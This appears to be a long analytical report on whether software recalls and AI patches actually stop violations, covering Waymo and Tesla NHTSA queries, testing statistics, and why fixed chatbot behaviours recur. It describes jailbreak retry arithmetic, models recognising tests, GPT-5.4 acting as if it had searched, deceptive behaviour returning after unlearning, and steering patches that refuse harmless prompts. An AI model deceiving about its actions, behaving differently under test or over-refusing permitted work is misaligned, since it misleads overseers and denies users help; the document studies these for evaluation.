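On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car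 drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

This incident looks different from the defect in the recall report. The car stopped correctly and signaled for help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The November update could therefore have completely fixed that defect while Waymo's cars kept passing school buses for another reason.

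Whether the remedy was adequate depends on how the problem is defined. Waymo's recall report describes one mechanism in the software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions the agency sent Waymo on 3 December, instead defines the problem by behaviour, as passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is out. The definition includes systems "on or off the vehicle" that help the car drive. The agency also asked about the role of remote workers.

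NHTSA's definition seems better for judging whether a violation continues, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever the cause. The courts in the water pollution cases took a similar approach to repeated breaches of the same limit. But a manufacturer can reasonably ask for credit for the part it fixed, and engineers need to know the cause to fix the rest.

### The query and Waymo's reply

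On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. In the query, which replaces the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA will examine why the later incidents happened and whether the remedy was adequate. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

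Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

The lack of citations is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that there were no incidents. Somebody has to record a violation and decide to issue a citation, and schools were closed for much of the summer. If a later update produced the improvement, Waymo's answer would suggest that the violations have stopped, but also that the November remedy was not enough to stop them.

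Some coverage of the query makes Waymo's record after the update look worse than it was. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions the 19 violations in Austin without dating them. That count comes from the letter of 20 November 2025, so it covers at most three days after Waymo finished the update.

By January the Austin district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Nineteen occurred in roughly the first three months of the school year and about five in the next eight weeks, so the weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.6. But schools close for Thanksgiving and Christmas, and if that took three weeks out of the eight, the later rate is about one per school week. There seems to have been some improvement, but the counts are too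 small and rough to measure it.

### What a count leaves out

Most incidents came after the fix, but this doesn't show that the fix failed, because the period before it was short. The faulty release reached most cars only in mid-September 2025, about 63 days before the fix on 17 November. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, the period after the fix was 354 days. A fix that did nothing would then have left about 85% of incidents in the later period, assuming the cars met buses equally often throughout. If the real share was 55%, incidents per day fell by almost 80%.

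Suppose instead that NHTSA stopped counting at the end of January, 75 days after the fix. If the fix did nothing, about 54% of incidents would then fall in the later period, so a share of 55% would mean no improvement.

Adjusting for time is not enough, because the most important factor is exposure, here the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. In its December 2025 request, NHTSA asked for this number for every car. The public has only a rough idea of it. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that the cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). That may include moving buses, which a car can lawfully pass.

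Waymo's exposure has probably risen because its fleet has grown. NHTSA estimated 2,000 affected vehicles in October 2025, and the recall covered 3,067. By November 2026, the 2,895 vehicles in the query made up about three-quarters of the company's cars, according to St-Pierre, which implies a total of about 3,900. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000, about five times as many. If the violation rate stayed the same, that fleet would illegally pass about five times as many stopped buses.

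The incident count also depends on how closely school buses are monitored. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News. A district without cameras might record no incidents even if Waymo's cars behaved the same way. The expected number of recorded incidents is N × p × d, where N is the number of encounters with stopped buses, p is the violation rate per encounter, and d is the share of violations that somebody records. A regulator needs to know how N and d changed to tell from the incident count whether p fell.

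Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Before a fix, a fleet meets 20,000 stopped buses and illegally passes 10 of them, or 1 in 2,000. After the fix it passes 20. Cameras record every violation in both periods, so two-thirds of the recorded incidents come after the fix. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the number of encounters after the fix:

| Encounters after the fix | Incidents after the fix | Violation rate after the fix | Change in the rate |
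|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 20 | 1 in 8,000 | Down 75% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | None |
| 20,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | Doubled |

In the first row, the number of incidents doubles while the rate falls by three-quarters. With so few incidents, chance could also explain part of any difference between the rates, so a regulator would need confidence bounds around each.

A regulator who knows the rate must still decide whether the remedy was adequate. The fleet in the first row is much safer per encounter, but it still broke the law 20 times. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. That comparison could help a regulator choose a tolerable rate, but the regulator would need exposure figures for human drivers as well as for the fleet.

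### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update with several parts. NHTSA opened a query into the remedy on 25 April 2024. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update.

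The agency had stronger evidence than the 20 crashes because it had tested updated cars itself. When the camera was obscured, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Such a test avoids the problem of exposure because investigators create the same situation for both versions, but it doesn't measure how often that situation arises on the road.

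NHTSA also objected that owners had to switch on part of the remedy and could easily switch it off again. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" Tesla had much analysis proving that the changes would improve safety. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released further updates outside the recall instead of including them in the remedy. NHTSA could ask Waymo the same question about any improvements since November 2025.

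Crash rates would have been hard to use in Tesla's case. NHTSA explains in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police report. The agency therefore studied how the crashes before the recall had happened. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. Investigators could look for the same pattern after a remedy without knowing the crash rate. If drivers still hit hazards that were visible for at least five seconds, the warnings aren't keeping them attentive enough.

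Tesla's quarterly reports are less useful for this purpose. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had received the update by the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't measure whether the update worked. NHTSA could seek further remedies or make Tesla limit where Autopilot operates, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The agency does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query.

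In another Tesla case, NHTSA decided that a problem had become rare and mild enough to drop. In July 2026 it closed an investigation into 695,000 cars that slowed down unexpectedly, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released a software update in early 2022. Reports of the problem fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). The investigation covered the same cars throughout, so growth in the fleet can't distort this comparison, though owners may have grown tired of complaining. NHTSA didn't wait for the number to reach zero, an approach that would be harder to justify for school buses, where a single failure could kill a child.

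### Using the procedure for chatbots

An AI regulator could copy several parts of this procedure. The simplest is a remedy date, which establishes which incidents count against the remedy. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished its remedy on 17 November 2025. xAI changed Grok piecemeal, which left no such clear date. A regulator could also require a provider to distinguish temporary measures from the final remedy. NHTSA (2026) did this in a recall of Waymo cars that might drive into floodwater. Waymo's restrictions on driving in bad weather counted only as an interim remedy while it developed a permanent one. Limiting an image generator to paying customers could likewise count as an interim remedy.

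Mandatory reports would be even more valuable. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version involved in each incident, its test results, and whether it had withdrawn the old version after each change. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. Canada's privacy commissioner got much less information from xAI. A recall query also gives a regulator a routine way to reopen a case without first proving that the fix failed.

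A chatbot receiving a request that could plausibly lead to a forbidden output is like a self-driving car meeting a stopped school bus. Dividing a chatbot's failures by all the requests it receives would be like dividing Waymo's illegal passes by all the miles its cars drive. Providers that keep logs can at least count requests more easily than Tesla can count crashes.

But Waymo owns every car in the recall and updated them all in 12 days, while Tesla still had about 24,000 cars left to update after two years. Many AI providers lack Waymo's control over what they have deployed. They often leave older versions in use, including some they can't update.

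A bus camera can also record an illegal pass even if nobody complains, but many fake nude images stay private. For chatbots, d is therefore low, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a news story that prompts victims to come forward. A regulator would also have to keep measuring p after the remedy date, because new jailbreaks could raise it again.

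## How much testing shows that a behaviour has stopped?

After a patch, a provider usually tests the system and reports that the forbidden output no longer appears. That report is very weak evidence after 100 tests and fairly strong evidence after 10 million. A simple formula shows how much the number of tests matters, but its assumptions often don't hold for tests of AI models.

### The rule of three

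Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from a stated set, on which the system's violation rate is p. The chance that every request passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester doesn't know p but can calculate an upper limit on it. Statisticians usually use the 95% limit, which is the rate above which fewer than 5% of such tests would find no violations. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

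Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients had a stroke, the drug might still cause strokes in as many as 1 in 1,000 patients. The regulators' guidance also advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the cases people happen to report. A court should be just as wary of estimating p from users' complaints.

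The table applies the rule to the running example, in which a system handles 50 million requests a day and a patch lowers p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million:

| Clean requests | 95% upper limit on p | Forbidden outputs a day at that limit | Chance of a clean run before the patch | Chance of a clean run after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500,000 | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 | 97% | 99.7% |
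| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 5% | 74% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 50 | Practically zero | 5% |

A test of 3,000 requests that finds no forbidden outputs is almost useless here. The unpatched system would have passed the same test 97% of the time, and the result is consistent with 50,000 forbidden outputs a day, 100 times as many as the system produced before the patch.

Three million requests without a failure would put p below 1 in a million. A system whose p is exactly 1 in a million would pass that test only 5% of the time, and a system would need a p of about 1 in 58 million to pass 95% of the time. A fairer test is larger and allows a few failures. With four failures, the upper limit on p is about 9.2/n, so 10 million requests with four failures would also put p below 1 in a million. A system with a p of 1 in 5 million would pass that test about 95% of the time. This design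 suits a rate duty, but under an outcome duty each of the four failures could be a breach.

### Retrying a reported prompt

A complaint often includes a specific prompt, and the provider naturally responds by trying it again, as xAI did with Offlimits's prompts. If the prompt produces the behaviour with probability q on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in k tries is again 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester needs 14 tries if q is 20%, 299 if q is 1%, and about 30,000 if q is 1 in 10,000.

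The same arithmetic applies to someone trying to get the forbidden output. A patch that cuts q from 20% to 1% raises the number of tries needed for an even chance of success from 4 to 69, which will deter a casual user but not someone who automates the tries with a script.

Larsen, whose experiments showed refusals flipping with the random seed and temperature, also measured how many runs a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, three runs matched it 95.1% of the time, and ten runs 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, which is reasonable for finding out how a model usually responds. But if the model answers a prompt in 3 of 20 runs, a majority vote still counts it as a refusal, and at that rate three runs would miss the failure 61% of the time.

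Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran far more repeats in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 replies to each. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its top-scoring reply, an automated judge found that 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one, but 74% did so at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

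Test results also depend on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A provider that retests only the wording in a complaint could therefore get thousands of harmless replies while a close paraphrase still drew a harmful one more than a quarter of the time.

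Running every prompt 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from 100 tries. They assume that success rates across harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have never succeeded after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is estimated from the data. For example, if 40% have never succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 20% will remain after 1,000. In tests of three automated attack methods on 159 requests, the predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The average error was 12 points for a simpler method that extends each request's observed success rate to 1,000 tries, which treats a request that never succeeded in 100 tries as if it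 never could.

One of the attacks succeeded less often than another on a single try but more often within 15 tries. Two patches could differ in the same way, so the one that looks better in single-try tests may be worse against people who keep trying.

### Tests that repeat one another

Only independent tests count in the rule of three. Suppose a tester writes 30 prompts, runs each 100 times and sees no failures. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, the repeats add no information, so the tester has effectively run 30 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would give.

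Repeated runs of a prompt usually add some information. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of tests, m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one prompt are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 275 independent tests, and the upper limit is 1.1%. Different prompts can also be too similar to count as independent tests if they share a template or an author.

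*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automated evaluation system, shows how much the unit of counting affects the result. The system made no errors of one kind on 20 independent components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of such errors. Dividing the same results into 54 finer units would lower that limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety verdict on the 20 components, the more cautious choice. A provider that reports a test with no violations should likewise disclose how many different prompts it used and where they came from.

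### Errors by the automated judge

Hardly anyone can afford to have people read 3 million replies, so testers use another AI model as a judge. If the judge catches only a share s of the forbidden outputs, the upper limit rises to 3/(n × s). A judge that misses half of them doubles the number of tests a provider must run.

Judges can disagree substantially. Larsen had two of them grade the same 35,005 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku classed 2,915 as full answers to harmful requests, but Llama 3.1 70B classed 940 of those, about a third, as refusals. The reverse happened only six times. Without human labels it isn't clear which judge was right, but a provider that chose the more lenient one would count far fewer violations. Other judges may miss very few unsafe replies. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked a judge's verdicts on 500 replies and found it had missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones.

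The same judge wrongly flagged 43 safe replies, and false alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If p is 1 in a million, a test of 3 million requests should produce about three forbidden outputs. A judge that flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000 would also raise about 3,000 false alarms, and people would have to check every flagged reply to find the real failures.

A tester can try to correct for the judge's errors instead. If f is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags, the simplest estimate of the true rate is (measured rate − f)/(s − f). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more refined method that also uses the judge's error rates. Such corrections work well for common failures. But to measure a p of 1 in a million, the tester would have to know f to within less than 1 in a million, which would take millions of human labels.

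Judges seem to be much less reliable on jailbreaks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers labelled 6,642 replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged. The replies were to harmful requests, many of them jailbreaks, and the reviewers found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. The reviewers saw only flagged replies, so the study doesn't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

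Angell and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, though with a stricter threshold and without jailbreaks. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 replies, 63% of safe requests would get at least one "harmful" reply over 10,000 replies each. Some of the rise from 1.6% to 74% may therefore come from the judge's errors rather than the model's behaviour. A provider accused based on automated verdicts can fairly ask for a person to look at the outputs.

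### Test requests and real ones

An upper limit applies only to the set of requests that the tester sampled. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI makes its tests resemble real use. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated judge counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers compare the predicted rates with the actual ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

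The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the live one. Overall, the method did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better for rates that changed substantially.

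The model is also less likely to recognise a more realistic test as a test and respond differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Outsiders without OpenAI's logs can use public collections of chats instead, but the average error rises from a factor of about 1.8 to about 2.4.

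The method still can't detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. In the running example, that rate would mean 1,500 forbidden outputs a day, three times as many as before the patch. The study also left out conversations with file attachments, so it would have excluded any request to edit an uploaded photograph.

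Another finding was that, for many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed when a new model was introduced. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. Still, a regulator who compares one week before a patch with one week after it could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for a fix.

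### Attackers choose their requests

Random samples of traffic contain few deliberate attacks. If 5,000 of 50 million daily requests were deliberate attacks, a random sample of 3,000 requests would probably include none. If the provider can identify such attacks, it can sample them separately.

This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that all the forbidden outputs come from those 5,000 attempts. After the patch, 50 of them succeed each day, so p among deliberate attempts is 1 in 100. If the patch had worked much better than that, 300 clean tests on such attempts would support an upper limit of 50 forbidden outputs a day. Supporting the same limit with tests on ordinary traffic would take 3 million clean tests. But the smaller number is enough only if other requests never produce forbidden outputs, and 300 tests can't establish that.

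Attackers also look for new prompts once a patch blocks the old ones, so last month's attempts are a poor sample of next month's. They retry too, and if the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100 per attempt, the chance that someone succeeds at least once in 299 attempts could be as high as 95%. A test report should therefore give the chance of a failure within a stated number of attempts as well as the chance per attempt.

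### Forecasting failures from near misses

Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of practical size. Jones and colleagues forecast them from requests that haven't yet produced the forbidden output but have some probability of doing so, called the elicitation probability, q. They convert each test request's q into a score, −log(−log q), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, which they extend to predict q for the riskiest request in a much larger set.

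The forecasts were fairly accurate on Claude models. When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. To save computation, they mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation, rather than the chance of any harmful reply.

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Even when they do, it can fail if the test set is too small to include a rare but dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that turns up once in 100 million requests. A test of a million requests would probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100. They tried the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic,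 measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two small experiments, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and also reduced the worst risks. The idea is appealing because a patch could then make a system both safer and easier to test, but the largest language model they trained this way had 8 billion parameters.

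Angell and colleagues use a different technique, importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity as it runs to make harmful replies more common, then correct for the change. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The results matched those of brute-force testing but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The technique requires the model's weights, so a provider could use it on its own system but a plaintiff normally couldn't. A regulator could ask the provider to run it and disclose the results.

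### Checking results as they arrive

A provider that keeps testing until it gets a clean run will eventually get one. Suppose the behaviour still occurs in 1 in 1,000 requests. A test of 3,000 requests will then come out clean about 5% of the time, and after 14 such tests there is about an even chance that at least one was clean. If the provider reports only that one, the 95% limit calculated from it can't be relied on.

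Sequential tests solve this problem because their guarantee holds no matter how often the tester looks at the results or when the tester stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the method as a bet against a hypothesis, on terms that are fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that it is false.

For example, a regulator might want evidence that p is below 1 in a million. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that p is 1 in a million or higher. Each clean reply multiplies the money by about 1.0000009, and each forbidden output divides it by 10. If p is exactly 1 in a million, the bet is fair, and if p is higher, the tester loses on average. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so a tester who reaches $20 can reject it with 95% confidence. Without any failures, this takes about 3.3 million requests,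 which is about 330,000 more than a fixed test needs, because the tester is free to stop at any time. Each failure adds about 2.6 million requests.

Researchers have begun to adapt sequential tests to language models. *CELEUS* (2026) describes an evaluation that stops as soon as the estimate is precise enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a method that lets auditors choose each new test based on earlier results, which is how people normally look for weaknesses.

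A provider can also run a sequential test on live traffic. The requests are then certain to be realistic, and a busy service receives plenty of them. In the running example, 3 million requests are only 6% of one day's traffic. But any forbidden output the provider finds has usually reached a user already, and the provider must store and grade private conversations. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test within a single task, checking an AI agent's steps as it works and raising an alarm when they start to resemble a failed attempt. That could stop some failures before they do harm.

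To detect the return of a violation, the monitor has to bet the other way, against the hypothesis that p is still acceptably low. Each forbidden output then increases the money and each clean reply slightly reduces it, so a long run of clean replies can use up almost all of it. Suppose the system runs for a year at 1 failure in 10 million requests and then worsens to 1 in a million. A monitor that had placed the opposite bet to the one above since the start of the year would raise the alarm almost six months after the change. Practical monitors therefore keep starting new bets, so that recent failures count fully.

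Jones and colleagues suggest that a provider could also track the highest elicitation probability among the live requests. If that number starts to rise, the provider may be able to patch the system before the first forbidden output appears.

### What testing can verify

Suppose a provider draws 3 million requests at random from its traffic in the first week of March and grades the replies with a judge that catches at least 90% of forbidden outputs. If people check everything the judge flags and find no forbidden output, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that p for that week's traffic was below about 1 in 900,000. An auditor with access to the logs could repeat the work. The claim covers only that version of the system and that mix of requests, so the provider would need new evidence after an update or a new jailbreak.

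No amount of testing can verify that a model will never produce a forbidden output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible requests of just 20 tokens, which is more than the atoms in the observable universe. A provider may instead be able to prove from the system's design that a forbidden output is impossible, for example by showing that it has removed the image editor altogether.

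## Why do behaviours that were fixed come back?

A recurrence is the return of a violation after a claimed fix. It usually has one of these causes:

- Residual chance: the patch lowered the violation rate, p, but not to zero, and the rare output came up again.
- A new route: somebody sent a kind of request that the patch didn't cover.
- Regression: a later change to the deployed system undid the patch.

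A provider can often work out the cause if it has stored a copy of the patched system, including the filters, instructions and settings in use on the day of the fix. Suppose it patched its system in March and measured p at 1 in a million. In one week of June it finds 900 forbidden outputs among 350 million requests, when it expected about 350. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 40, so something has changed. The provider can replay the failing requests many times on the March copy:

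| Cause | What changed after the fix | Result of replaying the requests on the March copy |
|---|---|---|
| Residual chance | Nothing | Rare failures, as expected |
| New route | The requests | Frequent failures |
| Regression | The system | Few failures, though the current system fails often |

The cause also affects whether the violation ever stopped. If the behaviour came back through a new route, the weakness existed all along and nobody had found it. If it came back because of a regression, the provider may have complied with the law for a while.

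### Why p rarely reaches zero

Training a model to refuse lowers the scores of the tokens that begin a forbidden answer. In the earlier example of two opening tokens, the model answered about once in 1,100 tries. If training lowers the answer's score by 7 points, the model answers about once in 1.2 million tries. With 50 million such requests a day, it would still give about 40 forbidden answers daily. Each further point divides the chance by about 2.7, but the chance never reaches zero. A recurrence of this kind doesn't mean the system has become worse.

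### What filters and fine-tuning leave in place

New routes to a fixed behaviour exist because most patches suppress the behaviour without removing the model's ability to produce it. A filter is the clearest case because it leaves the model unchanged. The forbidden outputs return if the provider removes the filter or if users reach the model through an app without it.

Filters can also be too literal. *P2PATCH*, a study of software repair (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar example from ordinary software. A malicious archive could make an unpacking library write files outside the intended folder, so in 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. But if the folder was called "target", a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed the check, so files could still end up there. The developers closed that gap in 2025.

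Fixed behaviours seem to come back often. Iranmanesh and colleagues had AI agents repair 101 known security flaws, then had another agent attack each repaired program. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original attack.

Many filters for AI systems are classifiers, which are models trained to recognise certain kinds of text or image. They handle rewording better than a list of banned phrases does, but they still make mistakes. WildGuard, a classifier for chatbot conversations, was tested on whether it could recognise refusals among 202 replies. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 92.6% of the replies, but missed 11 of the 78 refusals. Recognising deliberately disguised harmful content is probably harder than recognising a refusal.

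In the running example, a filter that caught 93% of forbidden outputs would cut them from 500 a day to 35. A stricter filter could catch more, but if it wrongly blocked even 1% of harmless outputs, it would block about 500,000 of them a day. So providers have a reason to accept some misses.

Unlike a filter, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It makes the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, but it usually doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. A request in another language or an unusual format may differ enough from those examples that the model still answers it.

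### PatchBench

Providers can also use activation steering, which pushes a model towards refusing by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the provider turns it off.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely steering repairs a known failure. They gave eight open models 15,314 harmful prompts from public collections and selected 400 replies, 50 from each model, that people confirmed as usable harmful answers. They then applied four steering methods to four of the models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

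For each failure, another AI model wrote 19 harmful variants of the prompt, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote 10 harmless prompts that shared the original's structure or alarming words. A precise patch would make the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the harmless prompts. The table averages the results over the four models. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge.

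| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | – |
| CAST | 73% | 20% | −1.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 10% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 17% | −6.0 |
| AST | 90% | 48% | −16.5 |

AST, which pushes every reply towards refusal, blocked the largest share of harmful prompts but also refused almost half of the harmless ones. On Google's Gemma model, it refused 72% of the harmless prompts. The other three methods vary the push according to the prompt. They refused fewer harmless prompts but let more harmful variants through.

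General tests can miss this damage. On the Llama model, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but it lowered the share of harmless prompts that the model answered by 26 points. A provider could truthfully say that its patch blocked the reported prompt and left general performance intact, even though the model now refused many reasonable questions.

Canesse and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a failure to correct, even if it was useless or harmless, so the results don't show how many of the remaining replies were dangerous. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that counting replies this way overstated harmful successes by a factor of two to three when it tested attacks on the models they were developed against. On the other hand, all the variants in PatchBench were close to the original prompt, and a determined attacker would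 try more distant ones.

### Unlearned material that returns

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget something, such as a copyrighted book or dangerous biology. So far, it mostly seems to hide the material. Erasing it would be a more complete fix than a filter or a trained refusal.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. After unlearning, the model did badly on questions about hazardous biology. The researchers then trained it briefly on ordinary encyclopedia text, harmless biology papers or some of the material it had unlearned. Nearly all of its earlier performance returned within 200 training steps, although one method held up fairly well against the encyclopedia text. None of the methods withstood training on related documents.

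Unlearned behaviour can return as easily as unlearned knowledge. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained models to stop giving deceptive answers, then retrained them on examples of the old behaviour. One version gave deceptive answers 2% to 3% of the time after retraining on ten examples, and 88% of the time after retraining on 25.

Retraining can bring back a behaviour even when the new data contains none of the forbidden material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on descriptions of the characters. Such harmless training can make a model reproduce text it was supposed to have forgotten. Earlier work attributed this to the shared topic, but the paper found that similar sentence structure mattered more. A provider could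 easily check new training data for a forbidden subject, but checking for similar syntax would be much harder.

One explanation, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), is that current unlearning methods mostly change the few directions along which a model's internal representations vary most, and later training easily restores these. When the paper's method changed the directions with less variation instead, substantially less knowledge came back. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how related but harmless text can revive the old answers. Its theory covers only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, whereas models learn most of what they know in pre-training.

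A model can also appear to resist relearning forgotten material because the unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of a Llama model after unlearning. Two versions that had kept their general abilities regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed before retraining. An expert who tells a court that forgotten material didn't return should also show that the model still works.

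Unlearning is most fragile when a provider publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then retrain them. A provider that keeps the weights private has a remedy that takes little compute. The Gauss-Newton paper found that adding the same stored change to the weights after fine-tuning suppressed the hazardous knowledge again, even in models retrained on the forbidden material. The provider would have to do this after every update and check that it worked.

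These results are also relevant to the Munich song lyrics case, in which the court held that the model itself contained unlawful copies. If OpenAI made a model unlearn a lyric and harmless training brought the lyric back word for word, GEMA could argue that the copy had been there throughout. The argument would be much weaker if somebody had retrained the model on the lyric, because the model could have learned it again.

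### Fixes that fit only the test

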